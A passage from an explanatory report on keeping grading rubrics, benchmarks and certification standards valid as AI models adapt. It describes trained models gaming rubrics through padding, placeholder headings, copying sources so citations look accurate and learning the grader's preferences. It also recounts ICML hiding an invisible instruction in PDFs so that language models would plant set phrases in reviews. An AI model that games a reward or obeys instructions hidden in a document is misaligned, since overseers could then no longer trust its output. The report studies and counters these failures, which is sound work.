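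The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring a client's decision. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In the results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

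The sixteenfold rise from 2.5% in 13 months suggests that being good at meeting criteria but bad at finishing jobs was a limitation of the models of 2025, not a permanent one. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five, so a company that uses it for this kind of work needs someone who can recognise which projects fall short.

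## Changing rubric criteria during training

When a question keeps the same rubric throughout training, a habit that earns credit, such as adding a safety disclaimer, earns it again at every later step. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the criteria during training or by looking for weaknesses in the rubric before training starts. Some methods add requirements that the rubric lacked, while others only change how existing requirements count toward the score.

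### Writing new criteria from the model's answers

A model's own answers can show what its rubric has missed. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used this idea in a method called OnlineRubrics. They started with human-written rubrics, which averaged about 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for science questions. At each training step, the method does the following for every question:

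1. The current model writes a set of answers, and an earlier version of it writes another set. The earlier version is either the original model or the model from the previous step.
2. A separate language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from either set. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that an answer is gaming the rubric.
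3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new ones.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current model's answers on the human-written and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the model.

Suppose two answers about paracetamol differ on whether cold-and-flu sachets count towards the daily limit. Comparing them could produce the criterion that the doctor forgot. But o3-mini would have to identify which answer was right, and the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that both answers made.

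Rezaei and colleagues also give a formal reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of verdicts on a complete set of criteria, of which the rubric contains only some. Then

size of the error in the average update ≤ *S* × total weight of the missing criteria,

where *S* measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Each correct criterion that o3-mini adds lowers this limit. The result doesn't cover criteria that are wrong, which can push the update in the wrong direction.

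The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares its answers with those of a reference model. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length:

| Training on general questions | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% |
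| Human-written rubric plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The largest gain over the human-written rubric is 8.6 points, but 2.4 after correcting for length. The human-written rubric did not improve the corrected score, so its apparent success on this benchmark came largely from longer answers. The fixed general requirements, taken from the earlier work on checklists, where they were added to stop padding, did about as well on the corrected score as the version of OnlineRubrics that compares answers with the previous step.

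OnlineRubrics had a clearer lead on Arena-Hard, with win rates of 55.7% and 56.5% compared with 53.8% for the fixed requirements. After training on the science questions, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to at most 38.1%, a gain of about four questions on a 198-question test.

New criteria can also encourage padding. In one of the paper's examples, a chemist asks for a list of hazards and an economical way to make a compound from glyoxal. o3-mini added 13 criteria. One calls for a concise answer, but others call for reaction monitoring, a purification strategy, an alternative route and advice on scaling up, none of which the chemist had asked for.

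### Criteria that draw on web searches

A language model that writes criteria from memory may lack the relevant facts. This is a serious problem for DR Tulu, a small model that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes long answers with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore used GPT-4.1 to write the initial criteria from documents it had retrieved about each question. These criteria stay in the rubric throughout training.

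At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the model's answers to a question, along with the material the model found. GPT-4.1 writes positive criteria for useful new information and negative ones for bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers.

The list of added criteria would otherwise keep growing, so a program prunes it. The program deletes any criterion on which all the answers score the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps those at the top. Among eight answers, for example, a criterion that four meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it ranks above one that seven meet, which has a standard deviation of 0.33.

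The program also removes criteria that no answer meets. If all eight answers made the mistake about sachets, the program would delete a criterion forbidding it. This does no immediate harm, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers. But GPT-4.1 would have to write the criterion again once some answers avoided the mistake.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Training with only the initial criteria, without the evolving ones, lowered the average on three of the benchmarks by up to 2 points, so most of the 11.7-point improvement probably came from other parts of the training. But the gap between the two versions widened as training went on, as one would expect if the model gradually had less left to learn from the initial criteria.

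The method also works with a weak grader. After 1,000 steps, DR Tulu averaged 59.6 with the two GPT models and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model it had started from, both wrote the criteria and graded answers against them. But the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that some models had learned the training grader's preferences, a problem that new criteria don't fix.

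### Scoring a random subset of the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a change that needs far fewer resources and no new criteria. They first trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a fixed rubric, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations.

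Claude's score, which served as the reference, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. A separate model trained on science questions declined more steeply. Its reference score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600. By then its answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the maximum length.

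Rubric Dropout omits a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. In the notation used earlier, with *m* equal to 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that is absent, the formula is

reward = (m₁w₁g₁ + m₂w₂g₂ + … + mₙwₙgₙ) / (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₙwₙ).

All answers to a question share the same subset within a step, because different subsets could give identical answers different scores. The short paracetamol answer, for example, meets items 1, 2 and 3 of the rubric but not 4 and 5. If the grader scored one copy on items 1 to 3 and another on items 3 to 5, the copies would get 1.0 and 0.33, and training would treat the first as much better. A shared subset also gives every answer in the group the same denominator, which cancels out when GRPO computes the advantages.

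Dropout adds noise to the reward but doesn't change, on average, which answers score higher. If the program omits a share *f* of the criteria, an answer's expected lead over its group is multiplied by 1 − *f*, and GRPO's rescaling largely undoes this. The noise is greater when the lead comes from fewer criteria. Suppose an answer leads by 10 points of weight and the program omits each criterion half the time. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is either 10 or 0 at each step. If ten criteria contribute one point each, the lead is between 3 and 7 about nine times in ten. The noise might slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

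The reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter models were:

| | Fixed rubric | 30% omitted | 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, peak | 31.2% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| HealthBench-Hard, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA, peak | 67.5% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| ResearchQA, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is the largest in the study, but even there dropout only slowed the decline. With half the criteria omitted, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 under the fixed rubric.

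The largest gain on HealthBench-Hard was 3 points, from 23.2% to 26.2%, for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers repeated the dropout run, the model scored 23.1%, so the medical gains are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same experiment. The 8-billion-parameter model's gain in science is more convincing because it is more than twice as large and appears at both dropout rates, but the researchers did each of those runs only once.

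Randomly omitting criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks. If the program keeps three of the five paracetamol items, there are ten possible subsets, none of which mentions sachets. The long, dangerous answer beats the short one on nine subsets and ties on the tenth.

### Near-duplicate criteria

Automatically written rubrics often repeat the same requirement. One medical rubric in the study covers nursemaid's elbow, an injury common in small children, and three of its criteria reward saying that the injury becomes rarer after about age five. If the program omits each criterion independently with a probability of 50%, at least one of the three remains 87.5% of the time, and an answer can still earn credit for that statement.

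Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and omits or keeps each group as a whole. In the example, the shared requirement would then disappear about half the time. The average reference score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size.

The 2.8-point gain comes from the repeat runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where Block Dropout scored 25.9% and ordinary dropout scored 23.1%. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, at 26.2% to 25.1%. The science gains of 1.5 to 2.2 points are more consistent, but the researchers didn't repeat those runs.

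Grouping also doesn't improve criteria that were poor to begin with. The nursemaid's elbow rubric requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each. Omitting this requirement half the time doesn't make it a better sign of a good answer.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried giving more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differed, much as DR Tulu's program keeps such criteria. With this weighting, the medical model averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the fixed rubric. They suspect that the weighting puts the most pressure on criteria the model is learning to exploit. The difference is small, and DR Tulu also continues to add new criteria, so the result doesn't show that its pruning rule is a mistake.

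### Revising criteria that the model fails

A rubric may state the right requirement so loosely that a grader credits answers that don't meet it. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether this varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but it still got the credit.

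Fan and Yoon tested how often graders give credit to answers that lack the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the relevant criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Removing the required content therefore affected grading less than it should have.

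MetaRubric tries to correct such errors in several steps:

1. It pairs each question with a version in which one fact has changed, such as the patient's age, and adjusts the rubric to match.
2. The grader rates whether an answer satisfies each criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. Only the lowest of the three ratings counts.
3. After each stage of training, the method adds weight to groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average.
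4. A language model proposes clearer wording for an ambiguous criterion. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

The weight changes are small. Each criterion's weight is its base weight multiplied by exp(*τ*), and *τ* changes after every stage by

0.1 × (failure rate of the group − average failure rate).

If the model fails a group of criteria 70% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, the group's weight rises by about 3%. A cap keeps every weight within about 20% of its base value so that minor requirements can't outweigh essential ones.

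The method accepts new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the original requirement hasn't changed. This keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does, but it also prevents revisions from adding missing requirements.

MetaRubric has a separate check for false claims. The grader rates how well the evidence supports the answer as a whole, and the rubric part of the reward can't exceed this rating. If the long paracetamol answer met all five items but got 0.4 for support, it would earn at most 0.4, less than the 0.6 the short answer could earn. This check would catch the error without an item about sachets, provided the grader knew the claim was false.

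MetaRubric raised the accuracy of three models by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with GRPO on a static rubric on PubMedQA, a test with 500 questions about medical research abstracts. But it beat the best of three newer GRPO variants by only 0.2 points (one question) to 1.8 points.

On the accuracy portion of HealthBench-Hard, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.0 with the full method and about 3 points less when Fan and Yoon froze the rubric's wording and weights. When they retrained the model from the start with the final rubric, it scored 9.0, barely above the original model's 8.8, which suggests that the final wording and weights don't explain the improvement. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of changes helps because it follows the errors the model makes at each stage. However, each result comes from a single run, and 3 points is about the difference between the two identical runs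 in the dropout study.

### Attacking the rubric before training

The methods above respond to answers the model has already given. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead look for loopholes before training begins. A language model writes a first rubric, and the method then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect, and describes the defect.
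2. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds but stops early if three rounds in a row produce no change. In a simple example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The first rubric checks only the city's name, so the repaired version adds a check for the false location.

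Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave a higher score to the better of two answers, across nine sets of answer pairs. RubricArmor averaged 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for the first draft. Chasing the Tail, the best competing method, averaged 74.0%. It refines criteria to distinguish between strong answers, which a rubric needs to do late in training, when most answers already meet the obvious requirements.

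The method works well only if the attacker writes an actual bad answer. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and was 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement didn't come from just adding criteria.

Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters were then trained on the repaired rubrics. RubricArmor outperformed rival methods in 13 of 15 comparisons. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% with RubricArmor, compared with 22.8% with Chasing the Tail. On HealthBench-Hard, the largest model improved most in completeness, but two rival methods raised its accuracy slightly more than RubricArmor did.

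By default, the same language model acts as the attacker, the judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If that model wrongly excluded sachets from the paracetamol limit, it would fail to flag the same error in an answer in all four roles. The rubric also stays fixed once training starts, so the model being trained can still learn to exploit any loophole that the attacker missed.

### Using a stronger grader or stopping earlier

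A developer could instead keep the rubric unchanged and use a better grader. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this, their medical model reached a higher peak on HealthBench and kept nearly all of its gain. In the other study, randomly omitting criteria (dropout) hardly changed the peak on HealthBench-Hard. The two studies used different models and questions, but they suggest that reducing grading errors helps a medical model more than dropout does.

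A stronger grader is expensive, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and training requires a grade for every answer. A moderately stronger grader is also not always enough. When Fan and Yoon trained a model with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the model's reward rose while its scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Stopping training earlier takes less compute and, in the dropout experiments, worked better than dropout alone. At its peak, the science model with the fixed rubric scored 67.5%, about 10 points above the later average of the best dropout run. The peak slightly overstates the model's performance because it is the highest of about 30 noisy measurements, but noise is unlikely to explain a 10-point gap.

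The developer needs a reference grader to find the peak, but only occasionally. The size of the science dataset implies that roughly 20,000 training answers were graded between checks, while each check covered 703. If a developer can run these checks, dropout mainly protects against stopping too late. It may also raise the peak a little, as it did by about 2 points on ResearchQA.

DR Tulu shows the risk of stopping training too soon. Its average score rose from 59.6 after 1,000 steps to 65.6 at the end of a much longer run, and some benchmark scores that looked flat at first improved later. New criteria seem most useful in cases like this, where the model can still learn more than its original rubric rewards.

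It isn't clear how well these results carry over to leading models, because the largest model trained in these experiments had about 8 billion parameters. Language models also graded the results, except on a few tests with answer keys such as PubMedQA, and these graders may make some of the same mistakes as the ones used in training. A more independent test would be to have doctors blindly compare the medical answers from before and after each change.

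## Renewing benchmarks, review standards and certification

A developer can change a training rubric at every step because only one model depends on it. Benchmarks, review forms and technical standards have many users, who need to know the rules and want this year's results to be comparable with last year's. Institutions therefore update their criteria more slowly and usually keep part of a standard fixed while changing the rest.

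### Fresh questions on a schedule

The most direct way to stop models from memorising a test is to keep replacing its questions. *LiveBench* (2024) describes a benchmark that adds questions every month, based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and datasets. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so a program can mark it without using a language model as a judge. Each update replaces about one-sixth of the questions, according to *Position* (2026), so the whole test is replaced in roughly six months.

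LiveBench replaces a sixth of its questions each month, which renews the whole benchmark in six months only if the oldest questions go first. If it picked questions at random, about a third of the original ones would remain after six months. Even when the oldest go first, training data that end three months before the test could include about half of the questions.

LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, records when each problem first appeared in a public contest, so testers can leave out problems published before a model's training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) reports that this exposed contamination, where models had trained on test problems, and possible overfitting to HumanEval, an older and fixed set of coding problems.

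Renewing a benchmark helps only if somebody keeps adding problems and researchers use the new ones. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used a release of LiveCodeBench whose 1,055 problems date from May 2023 to April 2025. If a model's training data runs to the end of 2025, it could include all of these problems, so for that model the release is an ordinary fixed test.

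New problems may also be harder than old ones. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that LiveCodeBench's later contests are harder, so a model's score can fall after its training cutoff even if it hasn't memorised anything. The paper corrects for this using control models whose training data extend past the last problem. Nothing special happens to these models at the tested model's cutoff, so any drop in their scores there should come from difficulty alone:

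estimated leakage = tested model's drop − control models' drop

Suppose the tested model solves 50% of problems from before its cutoff and 35% of those from after it, while the controls fall from 70% to 60%. Harder problems explain 10 of the 15 points, which leaves 5 for leakage. This assumes harder problems lower everyone's score equally. If the controls have memorised some of the solutions, the extra difficulty will lower their scores less, and the calculation will overestimate leakage.

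### Comparing scores across versions

Examination boards have a long-established way to compare results from different versions of a test. They put some of the same questions, called *anchor items*, in both. Suppose two versions of a 100-question test share 20 anchor items, and a group of models takes each version:

| | Version 1, last year's models | Version 2, this year's models |
|---|---|---|
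| Anchor items | 60% | 72% |
| Whole test | 70% | 66% |

This year's models did 12 points better than the earlier models on the questions that both groups answered, even though their overall score was slightly lower. If they had also gained 12 points on the whole of version 1, they would have scored 82% on it, about 16 points more than they scored on version 2. Version 2 is harder by that amount, so the board can add 16 points to a version 2 score to compare it with a version 1 score.

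Anchor items are also the questions most likely to leak, because they stay in use longest. Suppose this year's models could answer only 64% of the anchor items without memorisation, but had memorised 22% of them and so scored about 72%. Their real gain would be 4 points, and the correct adjustment would be 8 points, not 16. The board therefore has to keep its anchor items secret and drop any that suddenly become much easier than the others.

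Unlike a person, a saved copy of an old AI model can take both versions of a benchmark without remembering the first when it takes the second. The versions then don't need shared questions, but the model must score somewhere in the middle on both. If it gets nearly everything right on one and nearly everything wrong on the other, its scores show only that the second is much harder. Companies also withdraw old models, so a benchmark's operator may not be able to test them again.

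### How long each version of ARC-AGI lasted

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are sets of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small games without instructions, so the player also has to work out the goal.

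The first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark remained difficult from 2019 to 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Foundation released the second version in March 2025. In May, François Chollet, who created the benchmark, and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on it. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November.

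Version 3 came out in March 2026, and scores rose even faster:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Part of the steepness comes from the scoring formula. For each level of a game, the score is

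(human actions / AI actions)²,

with a cap for levels where the AI beats the human baseline. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. With 1.2 times as many, it scores 69%. A model can therefore gain a lot of points by becoming moderately more efficient at games it could already finish. But the near-zero scores at launch were real failures. The test stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4%, and a total below 1% means that it finished very few.

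The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that this formula also prevents scores on version 3 from being compared with scores on the first two. Old models don't help link the versions either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both earlier versions, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and 7.8% on version 3.

The Foundation needed longer to build version 3 than OpenAI's models needed to solve it with an adapted set-up. It held a preview competition with six games in July 2025 and released the full set eight months later. Less than six months after that, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted set-up. At this rate, an organisation that wants an unsolved version available at all times has to start on the next one before it releases the current one. It has more time if it goes by the standard set-up, where GPT-6.2 Astra still loses almost 30 points.

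Building a version also takes a lot of work. The Foundation set up its own game studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, and kept only 135 for the benchmark. Participants received $115 to $140 per session, so the total was at least about $56,000. Each game had to be solved by at least two of the ten people who tried it, so the Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

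### What secret questions protect

The Foundation had also kept test questions secret in the first two versions, but it believes models overfitted to them anyway. The secret puzzles closely resembled the public ones, so a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think's recorded reasoning used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This is good evidence that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much those puzzles raised the score.

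For version 3, the Foundation therefore made the secret games deliberately different from the public ones. Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are for testing companies' models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks, and the last 55 are for a competition whose organisers keep the games under closer control. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games. The Foundation showed why by releasing a program that replays human moves to score 100% on them.

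Developers can still train for the general type of game. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning's test can't show what Anthropic trained on, but a second, independently made test can help check whether an improvement is general.

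### Who decides the test conditions

Whoever renews a benchmark also decides how to run it, which can change the ranking. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the official ARC-AGI-3 ranking with 30.2%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's objection that the official test discarded its model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3%.

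Chollet replied that it was fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software made specifically for the benchmark. This distinction seems sensible because a customer would use the general settings too. However, it means that different companies' models are tested under different conditions, which Chollet considers acceptable if everyone reports the settings and costs.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model. One run scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. The other used a set-up that preserved the model's reasoning, scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000. A reader who saw only the first score would have thought the model was well short of solving the benchmark.

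The annual ARC competition is stricter, requiring winning entries to be open source and able to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on version 2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The second version therefore quickly stopped being a hard test, even for developers who couldn't use the leading companies' models.

### Public rules and unpredictable checks

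Secrecy can be unfair to the people a standard applies to. An author can't meet an unannounced requirement, and a company needs time to change its product. One solution is to publish the principles and penalties but vary the checks. A conference might announce, for instance, that authors must keep the records behind every reported number, without saying whose records it will inspect.

In the earlier example of a conference with 1,000 papers, a decisive check took ten hours. If the organisers set aside 500 hours, they can check 50 randomly chosen papers this way. If five of these lack the evidence they report, the organisers can estimate that about 10% of all the papers do, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 22%. The same 50 checks would be almost as informative at a conference with 10,000 papers.

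This estimate requires random selection. If reviewers audited only papers that looked suspicious, they would catch more bad papers per hour but learn little about the ones that looked fine. However, a random audit leaves most bad papers undetected. Here it would find five out of about 100, so it has to deter the other authors or persuade the organisers to change their criteria.

ICML ran an unannounced check on its reviewers in 2026. Some had agreed not to use language models at all, while others could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the conference checked the first group:

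1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a person, telling a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They looked for the phrases in the submitted reviews, and a person checked every match.

The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. They removed the violating reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the papers' authors had nominated one of the violators as a reviewer. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

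False accusations are very unlikely, since an honest reviewer would have to use two arbitrary phrases by coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. The check is much less reliable at catching every violation. Language models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in most cases, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's output. The method also became public near the start of the review period.

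The violations made up about 1% of all the conference's reviews. The rate among reviewers who had promised not to use language models must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use them. The check caught hundreds of people who broke their promise, even after many reviewers could have heard about it. Baumann and colleagues call such a ban impossible to enforce, which is true if enforcement means catching everyone. The check will probably catch fewer people next time, so the organisers will need a new method.

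Reviewers had fair notice, since they had explicitly accepted the ban and ICML's *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have their own papers rejected. But the penalty also fell on co-authors, who may have done nothing wrong. The check measured only whether reviewers had followed the rule. Agarwal and colleagues make no claim about the quality of the reviews they removed, some of which may have been better than the careless human reviews that stayed.

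### Testing an AI assistant again after a change

Scientists use systematic reviews to find and combine all the relevant studies on a question. This can mean reading tens of thousands of abstracts, and many teams now want a language model to do some of the screening. A test done at the start of a project may not remain valid, because the model, its instructions and the studies can all change.

*ARISMA* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) proposes guidelines under which permission to use AI is temporary. Before screening begins, the team tests the model on abstracts that people have already classified, including "sentinel" studies known to be relevant. Depending on the result, the model may rank abstracts for people to read or recommend exclusions for people to check. In reviews with serious consequences, such as those behind medical guidelines, the model can at most assist or act as a second reviewer.

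The team must repeat the test when:

- the model, its version or its settings change;
- the team changes the prompt or the rules for including studies;
- the collection of studies changes substantially;
- the model misses sentinel studies, gives unstable answers or has its decisions overruled more often.

Moghaddam and Alipour prefer these triggers to a fixed timetable, which could leave a team using an untested model for months after an update. But the first trigger works only if the team knows about the update, and companies can change the models they host without notice. Scheduled tests would cover these unannounced changes. ARISMA requires them for *living reviews*, which a team keeps updating as new studies appear, but makes them optional elsewhere.

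The number of sentinel studies matters too. If a model finds all 20 studies in a random sample of relevant studies, it could still be missing up to 14% of relevant studies, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses no more than 5%, it would have to find all the studies in a random sample of 59. Sentinel studies are usually well known and therefore easier to find, so the model may miss more than these figures suggest. A team that adjusts its prompt until the model finds every sentinel study needs different studies for the final test.

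Researchers consulted 21 experts on the ARISMA guidelines, and the experts suggested clearer rules on logging and on when to stop using a model. Their suggestions helped fill gaps in the guidelines, but only a comparison of finished reviews could show whether teams that follow ARISMA make fewer mistakes.

### Living guidelines in medicine

Some medical organisations use living reviews to maintain *living guidelines*. They keep searching for new studies and revise a single recommendation when the evidence changes, without waiting to rewrite the whole document. Each version has a date, so a doctor can tell which advice is current.

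The World Health Organization revised its guidance on COVID-19 drugs as the virus changed. In September 2021, it conditionally recommended a combination of two antibodies, casirivimab and imdevimab, for patients at high risk. A year later, it strongly recommended against the combination because laboratory evidence indicated that the antibodies no longer worked against the variants then circulating.

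The old recommendation to prescribe the antibodies became outdated because the virus changed, not because anyone gamed it. A hospital audit that still gave credit for prescribing them would have rewarded a useless treatment. Criteria can therefore need renewal even when everyone who uses them is honest.

Living guidelines take a lot of work, since experts have to keep searching for new evidence and meeting even in months when nothing changes. They make most sense for important decisions where new evidence is likely to change the advice. A review every few years is enough for settled questions.

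### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have a similar problem with AI in medical devices. Requiring fresh approval for every significant update may leave patients with an outdated version, but if manufacturers can change the software freely, the original approval soon means very little.

Under a US law passed in December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's guidance asks for three parts:

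1. a description of the changes the manufacturer expects to make;
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines and release the update without another application, provided the updated program still finds at least 90% of cases in a separate test and raises no more false alarms than before. Using the program for children would be outside the plan and would need a new application.

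The plan lets the manufacturer change the product while the pass mark stays the same. If the manufacturer tests every update on the same images, it will eventually choose updates partly because they happen to score well on those images, as with any reused test. Fresh images would prevent this, but doctors have to label them. The FDA also has to judge in advance which changes will be safe, so the plan suits predictable updates better than a switch to a different kind of model.

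### Revising European standards

European Union law often sets only general requirements for a product, such as adequate accuracy or safety. *Harmonised standards* supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests a standard from a European standards organisation, experts draft it, and national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission accepts the standard, it lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The company can show compliance in other ways, but these usually take more work.

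The listing refers to a particular dated version. The standards organisations review their standards at least every five years, but a revised version gives companies this legal benefit only after the Commission lists it. The old version often remains valid for a transition period to give companies time to adapt, but the process can be slow. A new edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, came out in December 2019, and the Commission listed the European version under its current medical device rules only in May 2022.

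Such delays are more serious for AI. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, and the standards organisations missed that deadline. Even the planned two years were longer than the 18 months it took the best scores on the second version of ARC-AGI to rise from 3% to over 95%. A standard that names a particular benchmark and pass mark could therefore be out of date when it takes effect. It would be safer for the standard to require a recent test with unseen questions, and for a separate document that experts can revise more quickly to name the test.

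That would also give more power to whoever maintains the shorter document. Large companies can already spare staff for years of committee meetings more easily than start-ups or patient groups, and they may favour tests that their own products pass. Publishing drafts, committee members' employers and the reasons for each change would make such favouritism easier to spot.

Companies and the public also need access to the rules. Standards organisations have traditionally sold harmonised standards, which can make it expensive to keep up with revisions. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profits access to four toy safety standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

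## Whether renewed standards can keep up with adaptation

Each round of renewing the standards takes work, so it matters how long further rounds keep helping. This is hard to test by experiment, because researchers can rarely run the same institution many times under different rules. Some have instead built mathematical models, which give clear results but rely on assumptions that real institutions meet only roughly.

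### When harder questions stop helping

One way to renew a benchmark is to have people look for questions that the current model gets wrong, then train the next model on them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analysed how far this process can reduce errors. In their basic model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a model that gets at most a small share ε of the current data wrong.
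2. People find the cases that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures with the original data and the failures from earlier rounds.

At the end, the models from every round vote on each question. If training left no errors, three rounds would be enough for a perfect result. Each model would have learned from the earlier models' failures, so no two would make the same mistake.

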